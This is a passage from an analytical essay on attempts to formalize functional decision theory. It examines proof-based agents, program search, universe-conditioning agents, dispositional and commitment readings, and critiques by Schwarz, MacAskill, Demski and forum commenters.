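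But proving that a program one-boxes doesn't show that it follows FDT, since a program that ignores its surroundings and always returns "one-box" also one-boxes. The result also depends heavily on the encoding. Slepnev wrote the prediction as a call to A, and so assumed, like the graph-drawers, that the predictor computes the agent's function. Demski and Garrabrant make the more general point that writing a decision problem with a slot for the agent already separates the agent from the rest of the world. They call this separation "most of the work", and an agent inside the world can't start from it.

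Provable implication may also be the wrong relation for formalizing counterfactuals. The chicken rule and the best-first search keep the agent from finding harmful implications in simple cases, but they don't distinguish what would have happened from what follows trivially from a falsehood. Soares and Fallenstein admit it is "not at all obvious" that logical implication is the right way to formalize counterfactuals. The "Low" program and Troll Bridge suggest that it isn't, at least for a theory that requires all and only the right things to vary. It is safer to say that proof-based agents often choose what FDT recommends than to treat them as a complete formalization of FDT.

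Demski accepts that toy versions of FDT fail in Agent Simulates Predictor, and he sees this as one of the failures that add requirements on logical counterfactuals. One notion of a logical counterfactual may fail while another succeeds, and he thought it reasonable to solve the easier case of a strong predictor first. This response is fair because FDT's central operator is undefined, so a failed definition of it doesn't refute the theory. But it also means no toy agent's failure can count decisively against FDT. The requirements could still turn out to be impossible to satisfy together, and Demski allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard.

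## Frameworks that avoid supposing the impossible

Proof-based agents run into problems because they have to reason about a program returning something it doesn't return. Several frameworks avoid this by replacing the impossible supposition with a possible one, such as that the agent runs a different program, lives in a different universe, or is a different kind of person. For the result to be FDT, the replacement must change everything that depends on the agent's function and nothing else.

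### Replacing the function

Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected one replacement, which they call FDT′, in which the agent imagines running a different function. Let $d$ be the function the agent actually runs. Under FDT′, $d$ goes through a set of other functions, works out how much utility the agent would get by implementing each of them instead, and then does what the best one would do.

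In Newcomb's problem, the predictor bases her prediction on $d$. The prediction therefore stays the same when the agent imagines another function controlling her choice, and the agent takes both boxes, like a CDT agent. To get FDT's answer, the agent would have to imagine the prediction changing to match the replacement function. But a reliable predictor of $d$ would change her prediction only if $d$ returned something else, so the agent would again have to suppose the impossible.

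This argument works if the agent imagines switching functions at the moment of choice. It is weaker if she imagines having run the other function all along, because the predictor would then have studied that function and filled the box accordingly, through ordinary causes. In MacDermott and colleagues' terms, this is updateless CDT, which one-boxes in both the opaque and the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. But it doesn't help with twins, because if the agent had always run a different function, her twin would still have run $d$, unless the imagined change goes back to whoever programmed them both. FDT′ can therefore avoid the impossible supposition for predictors who study the agent, but not for copies of her in general.

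### Searching over programs

A more recent version of FDT treats the world as a program, Env, which takes the agent's policy as its input and returns a utility. The policy is a program too. The decision rule is then very short:

$$\text{Policy}^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\text{Policy}}\ \text{Env}(\text{Policy})$$

The rule is to try every policy in the environment and use the one with the highest score. It has no *do*-operator, no graph and no variable for the output of the agent's own function.

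Consider a twin prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 10 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. A lone defector gets 20, and a lone cooperator gets −20. The environment is:

```
def twin_dilemma(policy):
    my_move = policy()
    twin_move = policy()
    return payoff(my_move, twin_move)
```

Suppose the two candidate policies are to always cooperate and to always defect. With the first, both calls return "cooperate" and the score is 10. With the second, both calls return "defect" and the score is −5. The search therefore selects the first. The payoffs of 20 and −20 never occur, because both players run the same program.

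The modeler could instead write the third line so that the twin runs a separate program, which stays the same while the search varies the agent's policy. Defection then wins, scoring 20 rather than 10 against a twin who cooperates and −5 rather than −20 against one who defects. The search rule is the same in both models, so the dependence between the twins comes entirely from the modeler's decision to write the same call twice.

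Program search still arguably makes FDT clearer. Programmers see nothing mysterious in calling a function twice and getting the same answer, whereas the idea that a mathematical fact influences two distant bodies puzzles many readers. Code also makes it easy to see where CDT departs from FDT. To get CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem, one adds a line that overwrites the agent's move after the predictor has run the policy. If agents could override their own programs in a way that no predictor foresaw, two-boxing would be right. A cosmic ray might change the move of an agent whose program one-boxes, and the agent would then leave with 1,001,000. But if agents can't override their programs this way themselves, the extra line misdescribes their situation.

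Program search also makes the agent updateless without an extra rule, because it scores each policy from the start of the problem. In transparent Newcomb, the predictor runs the policy on the input "full", and the search selects the same policy as the version of FDT that chooses among policies.

The search avoids the objection to FDT′ because the modeler substitutes the candidate program everywhere the agent's function appears, including inside the predictor's simulation. This is the change an FDT′ agent would have to imagine, and it is well defined as an operation on code.

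However, substitution works only where the modeler has marked a place for it. Suppose the twin runs last year's version of the agent's program, which differs in a few lines. The modeler could call the agent's policy for the twin's move, or give the twin a separate program. She could also call the agent's policy with probability $s$ and toss a fair coin otherwise, in which case cooperating scores higher once $s$ exceeds about 45%. The search does not help her choose among these models or estimate $s$. Equation (4) has the same limitation, since someone must supply its graph. Program search is a clearer notation, but it does not solve the problem of logical counterfactuals.

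A subtler problem concerns the scores of rejected policies. The agent that searches over policies is itself a program, and it usually differs from the candidates it tests. If the environment responds only to what a policy returns, the agent will get the winning policy's score, because it does what that policy would do. But a rejected policy's score is what some other agent would have received. To read it as what this agent would have received, we have to suppose that this agent's program had behaved like the rejected policy, which is impossible if the program is deterministic.

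Program search also goes beyond FDT when the environment responds to how a program works. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a predictor who rewards only agents who follow the rule of always taking the alphabetically first action. If Env can inspect the policy's code, the search will select a program that follows this rule and collect the reward. An FDT agent can't collect it, because she would still be following FDT even if her function returned the alphabetically first action. The modeler could prevent this difference by allowing Env to use the policy only by calling it, a restriction close to the extensionality condition in the optimality theorem for proof-based agents.

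Without that restriction, program search answers a designer's question about which program to install. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines an engineer who wants to build the agent that will get the most utility over its lifetime. He thinks her question is sensible, and that she would be wise not to build an FDT agent if someone is out to punish FDT agents. But he doesn't accept that the best program to install determines what an agent facing the boxes should choose.

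### Learning which universe one is in

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, avoid impossible suppositions by having an agent condition on its own actions. They describe their approach as a form of EDT but claim that it captures some of FDT's core intuitions without logical counterfactuals. In a footnote, they set FDT itself aside because it is hard to formalize in their setting, where agents act and observe many times in sequence.

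The agent has beliefs about *universes*, which are hypotheses about everything it will do and observe. After each action and each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to move probability toward the universes that made that event more likely. Its own action can therefore change what it expects other agents to do, whereas a standard Bayesian learner updates its beliefs about its surroundings only on what it observes.

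How much the action changes these expectations depends on how closely the prior $w$ links the agent's policy $\pi$ to its environment $\nu$, which may contain other agents. For a given pair, Meulemans and colleagues measure the link by

$$S = \log \frac{w(\pi, \nu)}{w(\pi)\, w(\nu)}$$

This is positive if the agent thinks the two are more likely to occur together than they would be by chance. If $S$ is zero for every pair, the agent that plans optimally chooses exactly as the standard learner does. Meulemans and colleagues prove that links always exist under a Solomonoff prior, which gives more probability to universes that shorter programs can generate. This is roughly because a universe whose inhabitants share code takes less code to describe.

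To choose, the agent works out how much reward to expect if it takes each action. If the universes are deterministic, taking an action rules out every universe in which the agent does something else. Meulemans and colleagues say the agent acts as if its action decided which universe it lives in. Because the agent starts out unsure which universe is actual, and therefore unsure what it will do, it doesn't need to imagine that a function had an impossible output.

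In their version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose the agent gives probability $c$ to universes in which the other player is a perfect copy, whichever action it takes. In the remaining universes, the other player's choice is independent of the agent's. Against a copy, cooperating is better by 1. Against an independent player, it is worse by 1. The advantage of cooperating is therefore

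$$c - (1 - c) = 2c - 1$$

so the agent cooperates if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

We can infer fairly safely from the definitions that this agent would take both boxes in transparent Newcomb, whereas an FDT agent takes one. When the agent sees that the second box is full, it discards every universe in which that box is empty. In the remaining universes, two-boxing pays 1,000 more, because even if two-boxing is evidence that the predictor made a mistake, it doesn't remove any money from the box.

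Letting the agent choose a policy before it looks wouldn't change this. To evaluate a policy, Meulemans and colleagues replace the agent's predictions of its own actions with the policy's choices, but keep its predictions of what it will observe at each step:

$$\rho^{\pi} = \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid \text{history})\; \rho(e_t \mid \text{history}, a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $e_t$ is the observation that follows, and $\rho$ is the agent's overall probability. The agent sees the full box before it chooses how many boxes to take, so the probability of seeing it is the same number $r$ for every policy. Planning to two-box on seeing a full box is therefore worth $1{,}000\,r$ more than planning to one-box. In FDT's calculation, $r$ would be 0.99 or 0.01, depending on the plan. An agent that conditioned on a whole policy before looking could get FDT's result, but Meulemans and colleagues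 set aside policy-based versions of EDT along with FDT.

Even against an exact copy, whether the agent cooperates depends on what it already believes about itself. It can condition on an action only if it gives that action some probability. Meulemans and colleagues therefore assume that every history has a positive probability, and point out that including one completely random universe is enough to guarantee this. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that it and its copy both defect, and gives the other 0.1% to a universe in which both choose by tossing fair coins. Cooperating would show that it is in the random universe, where the copy cooperates half the time, so cooperating is worth 1. Defecting is worth about 1.0005, so the agent defects. An FDT agent would compare 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting and cooperate, whatever it had expected to do.

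Yudkowsky and Soares criticize EDT for the same weakness. In their cosmic ray problem, an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she would then need a $1,000 medical check-up. If an EDT agent almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her, so she expects it to lose her $900. She therefore takes the $1, and her belief that she loses money when she takes the $100 turns out to be accurate.

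Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that $S$ would also pick up links unrelated to similar reasoning. If the agent thinks it tends to have a lesion in universes where it smokes, smoking will raise its probability of having the lesion. This violates the "only" half of FDT's condition. Their framework explains well how an agent could come to cooperate with others like itself without seeing their code, but they are right to classify it as EDT.

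### Being a different kind of agent

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests a simpler replacement, in which the agent supposes "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This is an ordinary contingent claim, because some possible agents do choose A. Those agents may not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that would matter. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes write similarly, for example when they explain that an agent refuses to pay a blackmailer because it benefits from being "the kind of agent" who refuses.

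Schwarz also points out that FDT closely resembles two earlier proposals, Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and the theory in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*. Cases like blackmail and the twin prisoner's dilemma motivated both. Gauthier's "constrained maximizer" keeps to a cooperative arrangement with people she expects to do the same, even when she could gain by cheating. This disposition benefits her through an ordinary causal effect, since others can often detect it and are more willing to deal with her as a result. The version of the paper that Schwarz refereed mentioned neither Fisher nor Gauthier, though the public version lists a 1994 article by Gauthier among works with similar ideas.

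When a predictor has examined an agent, it works well for the agent to suppose that she had a different disposition. In transparent Newcomb, if she had been the kind of agent who takes both boxes on seeing them full, the predictor would probably have noticed and left the second box empty. She therefore takes one box, as an FDT agent does, as long as she doesn't hold fixed that the second box is full. A dispositional theory must also be updateless to match FDT, like the rules on MacDermott and colleagues' graphs.

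Schwarz's contingent supposition gives a different answer from FDT in Procreation, his case of a man whose father followed FDT. An FDT agent has the child because he imagines his father's choice changing along with his own. An agent who supposes only that he himself is the kind who stays childless holds his father's decision fixed, so he can stay childless without imagining that he might never have existed. Contingent supposition thus avoids a result that Schwarz finds strange, but only by departing from FDT. He says explicitly that FDT's supposition concerns what FDT recommends in general, not just the agent's own disposition.

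The difference is clearest when two agents reason alike without a shared origin. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently develop the same decision theory, much as humans and aliens might both discover arithmetic. Suppose a human plays the twin prisoner's dilemma against such an alien. If she imagines having been a different kind of agent and traces the causal effects, the alien's choice doesn't change, so she defects. An FDT agent cooperates because both players' choices depend on the same function.

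She could instead read the supposition evidentially, asking what she would expect if she learned that she was the cooperating kind. That would be good evidence about the alien, so she would cooperate. But in Neal's version of the smoking lesion, where the lesion influences which decision rule people adopt, learning that she was the smoking kind would also be evidence that she had the lesion. She would then refrain, whereas an FDT agent would smoke. The evidential reading lets the lesion vary with her choice, while the causal reading holds even the alien's choice fixed. Some other reading might get both cases right, but it would need an account of subjunctive dependence, which FDT lacks, to explain why the alien's choice varies with hers and the lesion doesn't.

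### Keeping a commitment

Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents act as they would ideally have precommitted to act. They present this as an advantage, since real precommitments take foresight and sometimes money. One could also treat it as the whole theory. An agent would resolve, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to bind herself to do, and then keep that resolution. A blackmail victim refuses to pay because she would have wanted to bind herself to refuse before the blackmailer decided whether to threaten her. A hitchhiker pays the driver for the same kind of reason.

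This reading makes the odd recommendations easier to understand. Someone who takes the left box in Bomb is keeping a resolution that was very likely to serve her well but turned out horribly. She doesn't have to believe that she can change the past, or that burning to death is the rational choice at that moment. Someone being blackmailed can agree with Schwarz that paying would be rational and still refuse, because she regards keeping her earlier resolution as a separate consideration. This would be a large concession for Yudkowsky and Soares, who present FDT as a theory of rational choice and would not want to describe it as a useful way of binding oneself to irrational acts.

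The commitment reading also has trouble with predictions that come before the commitment. Suppose a predictor studies an agent on Monday and fills the boxes for Newcomb's problem. The agent makes her resolution on Tuesday and chooses on Wednesday. An FDT agent one-boxes on Wednesday, but a CDT agent has no reason on Tuesday to bind herself to do the same, because nothing she does can affect Monday's prediction. She has reason to bind herself only for future problems. Yudkowsky and Soares cite earlier work which similarly concludes that a CDT agent who could rewrite herself would give up CDT for future dilemmas but keep it for those already under way.

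The resolution could cover Monday's prediction if it required her to do what she would have wanted on Sunday to bind herself to do. But on Tuesday, the consequences of the resolution give her no reason to extend it that far back. A defender can reply that the difference rarely matters, because hardly anyone has faced a sufficiently accurate predictor before making such a resolution. That may be true in ordinary life, but the dilemma stipulates such a predictor.

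What the agent would have committed to also depends on what she knew at the time. In logical counterfactual mugging, she would bind herself to pay before working out the digit of pi, but not after learning that it was odd. Specifying a date for the commitment doesn't settle what she would have done, because the digit was the same all along and she might never have considered the problem before learning it. A theory of commitment would have to specify a state of ignorance for her to reason from, much as a formalizer who uses a logical inductor has to choose a timestep.

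Agents who can make commitments still need counterfactuals, as another dilemma shows. Ten agents each decide whether to spend $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten do. They can't communicate, and they all reason alike. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, FDT agents would all vote, while CDT agents would stay at home unless they already expected the others to turn out. If one agent had bound herself to vote, the commitment would cost her $1,000 if the others were going to stay at home regardless, but gain her $999,000 if their choices vary with hers. So she has to know what depends on her commitment before she can tell which commitment to make. Defenders of the commitment reading can accept this, because they mean it to explain updatelessness and treat the choice of counterfactuals as a separate question. But the reading then replaces only the updateless part of FDT,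 and the impossible supposition is in the part that deals with counterfactuals.

### Whether the supposition is essential

The FDT paper gives some support to both answers. In the main text, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their notion of dependence requires impossible suppositions. But they explain in a footnote that they refer to a logical object only to simplify the exposition. The alternative is to say that the two decision-makers depend on each other, without adding that both implement such an object. They take no position on whether such objects exist. They also leave open how an agent imagines the alternatives, provided that all and only the right things change. On balance, the paper suggests that this pattern of changes is essential to FDT and that the impossible supposition is a way of describing it.

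To show that the supposition is unnecessary, a formalizer would need a rule that gives the same verdicts without it. The rule should have the agent cooperate with the alien and smoke in Neal's version of the lesion case. Program search does both if the formalizer writes the alien's move as a call to the agent's policy and writes no such call for the lesion. But she needs a reason for modeling them differently. If her reason is that, had the shared function returned something else, the alien would have chosen differently but the lesion would have been the same, then she has made the impossible supposition herself before the search begins.

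Her reason could instead be that two systems run the same program if they go through corresponding steps on every input, as in Chalmers's account of computation. The alien meets this condition and the lesion doesn't, and the condition involves only things that can happen. So FDT seems able to avoid impossible suppositions for exact copies. Nobody has a comparable rule for a twin who runs last year's program or a predictor who works from notes. Until someone finds one, a formalizer who wants to include them will have to stipulate how their behavior varies with the agent's, or ask what they would have done if the agent's function had returned something else.

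## What peer critique has caught and what it cannot settle

When a formalizer has to stipulate part of her framework, other people's judgment is one of the few checks left. It can come from journal referees, whose reports to editors are usually confidential, from colleagues who comment on drafts, or from anyone who replies to a post on a forum such as LessWrong. Critics have mostly examined the FDT paper itself rather than particular formalizations of it, but their findings affect every formalizer who works from that paper.

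### A referee's report

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended that the editors accept a resubmission with major revisions. They rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one round of revision. Schwarz then published parts of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* to explain why the theory has gained little support among academic philosophers.

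Schwarz thinks FDT is wrong, but he didn't hold that against the paper, since published papers rarely convince him. He judged it on whether it made a significant point, was clear, placed itself in the existing literature and argued coherently, and he thought it did only the first. Most of his technical complaints would therefore matter just as much to someone who accepts FDT.

The manuscript he saw differed slightly from the public version, so some of his complaints may be about wording that Yudkowsky and Soares changed. He quotes a definition of fair dilemmas that mentions the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior", while the one MacAskill quotes mentions only her behavior.

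One complaint is that the paper switches between two different suppositions. Much of it reads as if an FDT agent asks what would happen if she performed a given act. Many causal decision theorists define expected utility the same way, so FDT would then be a special case of CDT with unusual opinions about what would happen. Elsewhere, the agent supposes that FDT's output is different. Schwarz points out that the two suppositions differ in blackmail cases. Refusing is said to be better because it makes blackmail less likely, but in a scenario without blackmail the agent never refuses anything.

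The public version has the same problem. Its general formula uses the probability of each outcome in a scenario where the agent performs the act after making her observations. If we apply this literally to transparent Newcomb, an agent who sees two full boxes takes both, but under equation (4) she takes only one. Yudkowsky and Soares present the general formula as common to CDT, EDT and FDT, so a formalizer could easily start from it and end up with the wrong theory.

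Schwarz advised dropping all claims about what would happen if the agent performed the act, and instead evaluating the act by supposing that FDT returns it. Later writers have mostly done something like this. MacDermott and colleagues have the agent set her decision rule, and MacAskill's notation for FDT refers to the output of the agent's algorithm.

But Schwarz's version of the supposition is broader than equation (4), because his agent supposes that FDT in general recommends an act, so that every FDT agent in history would perform it. The variable in equation (4) stands for FDT's output on this agent's probabilities, graph and observations. A father and son with different memories would have different variables, so in Procreation the father's choice changes with the son's only if the graph links those variables. Either Schwarz read the theory too broadly or the manuscript was less specific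 than the public paper.

### Supposing something false in mathematics

Schwarz also worried that anything would follow from supposing that FDT gives a different output. When mathematicians suppose something impossible in order to refute it, such as that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. An FDT agent who reasoned this way would conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the second box would be empty, hold a million, and hold a round square.

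Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the twin prime conjecture doesn't answer this objection, because nobody has yet derived a contradiction from the conjecture or from its negation. Their better reply is that FDT agents only need to answer questions such as how a predictor's prediction would change if FDT's output did, which may be easier than handling impossible suppositions in general.

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* suggests that the logic is the easy part of formalizing FDT, since systems such as hyperlogic, which lets one reason about rival logics, can already model what follows from an impossible supposition. FDT still lacks a rule for what else changes under that supposition. If 6288 + 1048 weren't 7336 but the rest of arithmetic stayed the same, subtracting from both sides would show that 0 isn't equal to 0, and then no number would equal itself. Alternatively, addition itself might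 change, so that it follows different rules in different cases. A formalizer who picks a logic in which contradictions don't spread still has to choose between these possibilities.

A related complaint is that an agent who supposes a false output would have beliefs that an ordinary probability function doesn't allow. She presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the output is something else, so she would be certain of some axioms and also certain that one of their consequences is false. The small graphs in the FDT paper avoid this only because they leave out the arithmetic that determines the function's output.

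MacAskill cited this objection in his critique, and Demski answered it in his comments on the draft. Demski argued that logical induction provides something very like probabilities without requiring certainty about everything that follows from known facts. He thought this was a substantial reply, but not that it defined the counterfactuals FDT needs. That seems right, because a logical inductor can be unsure of an output it hasn't yet proved, but an FDT agent may have to suppose an output that she has already ruled out.

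### Joyce's theorem

A representation theorem proves that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules acts as if she were maximizing expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that one such theorem, by Joyce, covers FDT as well as CDT. They argue that the two theories differ only in how an agent should imagine the results of her options, and that the theorem leaves this open.

Schwarz objected to the claim that FDT already had a representation theorem, though he didn't think it needed one. By his account, FDT conflicts with the theorem's first two conditions. One requires the agent's probabilities to remain coherent when she supposes an act, and the previous complaint casts doubt on that. The other requires that she perform the act in the scenario she supposes. This fails whenever supposing an output makes the matching act unlikely. In blackmail, for example, an agent whose function returns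 "refuse" will probably never be asked for money, and so will probably never refuse.

A formalizer could probably meet the second condition by having the agent choose policies. If the agent's function returns the policy "refuse if blackmailed", the agent has that policy even if nobody ever blackmails it. The formalizer would still have to deal with coherence.

Schwarz also asked about cases where FDT returns different acts in two problems. When the agent supposes a different output for the first problem, does the output for the second stay fixed? If it doesn't, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in the other. In equation (4) each input has its own variable, so the answer depends on how the graph connects those variables.

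### What the journals' decisions show

Work on FDT can get into academic journals. The *Journal of Philosophy* published Soares and Levinstein's *Cheating Death in Damascus* in 2020. Schwarz thought the rejected paper could also have been published after a few more rounds of major revisions. He said highly ranked journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and that the editors rejected this one mainly because it wasn't clear and accurate enough, not because outsiders wrote it.

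Neither decision is good evidence about whether anyone has formalized FDT faithfully, because a paper can be clear and well argued and still leave the theory's central operation undefined.

The replies to Schwarz didn't always address his technical points. A LessWrong user called dxu objected to his remark that a blackmail victim should obviously pay, since she is already being blackmailed. According to dxu, she might be only a hypothetical version of herself, and whether she is depends on whether she pays. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real, and that he saw no argument that the point was relevant to rational choice. They were arguing about whether FDT is correct, and agreeing with dxu about that would not settle whether Joyce's theorem applies.

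### Comments on a draft

Carl Shulman prompted MacAskill to write *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, hoping that a quick note would help explain why many rationalists take FDT seriously and academic decision theorists don't. MacAskill complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never settle what they mean when they say that FDT does better. In a comment on a draft, Demski offered prior-optimality as the standard.

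MacAskill responded by editing his text. He quoted the comment, said it was striking that the paper never mentions this standard, and added his objection about the two sandwiches. He also credited Demski with suggesting that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept two-boxing when the predictor relies only on something like nationality, but replied that FDT would then lose much of its motivation.

When the critique came out, Demski answered the edits in public. He agreed that the paper had "dropped the ball" by not giving a simple setting in which fairness and FDT's kind of success are well defined. But he thought the omission made sense, because the paper focused on cases where logical uncertainty makes it unclear what expected utility under the prior is. He also explained why the sandwich objection misreads the theory. The private comment had led to a better account of the standard but also a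 new mistake about it, which was caught only because the exchange continued in public.

Demski didn't write the FDT paper, and he presented prior-optimality as his own view of what FDT is supposed to achieve. He took the standard from UDT, and said he mostly wouldn't claim that FDT does better where the two recommend different acts. A formalizer can adopt prior-optimality as Demski's interpretation, but can't cite it as part of the written theory.

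The exchange also clarified what FDT evaluates. MacAskill couldn't tell whether it was meant to assess acts, agents, decision procedures or the outputs of decision procedures. He compared this to chess, where checkmate determines who has won, but a player who wants to win follows rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. If FDT is advice about which procedure to run, he argued, it isn't a rival to CDT and EDT, which assess acts directly. He preferred to apply CDT separately to acts and to people. On that approach, it might be right to defect in a prisoner's dilemma and also right to be the sort of person who cooperates.

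Demski adopted MacAskill's vocabulary and suggested that FDT assesses "the output of the algorithm given these inputs". This wording is clearer than much of the FDT paper, and it matches the variable in equation (4). Formalizers can also use it to check that a rule ranks the algorithm's outputs rather than whole agents or bodily movements.

In the same notes, Demski argued that CDT must eventually face FDT's problem too, because physics is mathematics and so physical counterfactuals are mathematical ones. A commenter replied that we can describe a physical system by equations and still ask a well-defined question about what would happen if its state suddenly changed. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

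### A counterexample on a forum

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* presents a twin prisoner's dilemma in which the twins have different roles. Someone clones a deterministic agent, and chance makes one of the two a guard and the other an inmate. Each learns her own role, and they can't communicate. The guard always gets 1 more than an inmate would in the same position:

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
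|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | inmate 3, guard 4 | inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | inmate 5, guard −4 | inmate −1, guard 0 |

According to the post, an agent who follows equation (4) will defect. As the guard, she sets her function's output for the input "guard". The inmate's act depends on the output for "inmate", which is a separate variable. A function can return different outputs for different inputs, so she treats the inmate's choice as fixed, and defecting gives her a higher payoff whatever that choice is. The inmate reasons the same way, and they get 0 and −1 when they could have had 4 and 3.

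Before learning her role, the agent would prefer to commit herself to cooperating. The post concludes that FDT would advise her to stop following FDT, which is the same objection Yudkowsky and Soares raise against CDT. Adding a shared computation upstream of both outputs wouldn't help, because the *do*-operator cuts the arrows into the variable she sets.

The commenter Menotim replied by quoting the footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer policies to single actions. An agent who chooses a whole policy can choose to cooperate in both roles. Menotim added that early versions of UDT had the same fault and that the same change fixes both theories. The post's author accepted this, regretted not having read more carefully, and added a note at the top limiting the claim to the formulation in the paper. The author was also disappointed that the paper's main equation didn't include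 such an important difference.

Both of them accepted that equation (4) leads to defection, but this seems to be wrong. The post assumes that FDT is updateless. An updateless guard doesn't condition on being the guard, so she also counts the half of cases in which chance makes her the inmate. Her clone is then the guard and computes the same function on the input "guard". Let $q$ be the probability that the function returns "cooperate" for "inmate". If it returns "cooperate" for "guard", her expected payoff is

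$$\tfrac12\,[4q - 4(1-q)] + \tfrac12\,[3q + 5(1-q)] = 3q + 0.5$$

and if it returns "defect" for "guard", her expected payoff is

$$\tfrac12\,[6q + 0(1-q)] + \tfrac12\,[-5q - (1-q)] = q - 0.5$$

Cooperating is better by $2q + 1$, whatever $q$ is. The calculation for the inmate's output gives the same kind of result, so both cooperate. They both defect only if the calculation counts just the payoffs of the role the agent actually has, which amounts to updating on that role. The post's author had noticed that the paper's formulas don't make clear whether FDT updates, and the result in this example depends on whether it does.

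The author and the commenter agreed on a fix for a problem this example probably doesn't have. Menotim was still right about the footnote, and policies matter in other games, such as the one with the red and blue rooms.

### Who can judge a match

Yudkowsky and Soares can best say what they meant, and they could rule out many misreadings, but an author's explanations can go beyond the theory. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) gives Soares's replies to an anonymous reader, with a warning that some of his stances are stronger than FDT requires. The reader had suggested that FDT might just be a way to clarify ambiguous games, after which game theorists could get the right answer by their usual methods. Program search comes close to this, and would be a faithful formalization if the reader were right about what FDT is. But Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a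 rival to CDT and EDT, not a preparation for using them.

Colleagues know a lot that never got into the paper, but they can also be unsure whether a formal model counts as FDT. Demski pointed to modal UDT as a toy model that makes FDT more credible, but admitted it was "a bit awkward" to call it an example of FDT, because FDT was also supposed to use graphs and modal UDT doesn't.

Academic critics are good at finding unclear definitions and unsupported claims, and they have no stake in whether a formal version matches the informal theory. However, they may disagree with FDT's defenders about what a decision theory is for. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks this disagreement explains much of academics' lack of interest. A critic who believes that a choice must be best given what the agent now knows will see updatelessness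 as a mistake, and might "correct" a formalization by removing it.

Forum commenters vary even more. One who replied to MacAskill about predictors said they hadn't read the FDT paper and had assumed FDT was basically UDT.

Critics can show that a formalization contradicts something Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, but they can't certify that it matches the informal theory in every case, because the operator *true* is still undefined. Even Yudkowsky and Soares could only settle this by deciding what to add to the theory.

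### Stating the metaphysics first

*stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that these debates go in circles because people leave out what they really disagree about. Suppose that someone blackmails an AI the moment it comes into existence, before it can bind itself to anything. The post sees three main ways to make sense of refusing to pay:

- Other branches of reality exist, and the AI can affect whether it gets blackmailed there.
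- Refusing changes the past, or makes the present situation impossible.
- The AI might be the abstract computation that determines what happens in the physical world.

All three are metaphysical claims, and according to the post, defenders of FDT should say which they accept. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately took no position, which, according to the post, probably confused many readers, including the paper's referees.

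If Yudkowsky and Soares had taken a position on whether abstract computations exist, it might have helped with some of the disagreement, but Schwarz's main technical complaints would remain. Their general formula would still conflict with equation (4), and it would still be unclear whether Joyce's theorem applies.

Several commenters denied that FDT needs any unusual metaphysics. One said that an agent can have ordinary views about what exists and judge an action by whether it belongs to the most successful strategy. Another compared FDT to probability theory, which one can use without believing in branching universes. The post's author replied that even probabilities are slightly metaphysical, but that believing one's own reality might be impossible goes much further. The commenters have the stronger case for checking a formalization, because equation (4) yields the same choice from the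 same graph and probabilities whether the agent thinks the alternatives are real or treats them as aids to calculation.

Dai pointed out that his first post on UDT explicitly described the agent as a program that cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures. He agreed that the FDT paper played down this metaphysics, and didn't recall noticing that when the authors asked him to review a draft. Reviewers who share an author's assumptions can easily miss that the text leaves those assumptions out.

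Dai's comments also suggest where metaphysics could affect a formalization. If all possible worlds exist, it is natural not to discard the ones we don't observe. An agent can then pay in counterfactual mugging for the sake of a world where the coin landed heads. But there is no possible world in which a digit of pi is different, and it seems to Dai to make no sense to say that impossible worlds exist as well. The post's author suggested that an agent who has calculated the digit could still allow that she might be deluded. Another commenter objected that she would then be relying on an agent that reasons incorrectly.

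A formalizer who justifies updatelessness by the existence of other worlds therefore has a reason to treat coin flips and digits of pi differently, and her agent might refuse to pay in the logical version of counterfactual mugging. If she thinks of the alternatives only as tools for calculation, she has no such reason. Stating her view would help readers understand why her formalization differs from someone else's, but they still wouldn't know which of the two is FDT, because Yudkowsky and Soares gave no answer for the logical version.
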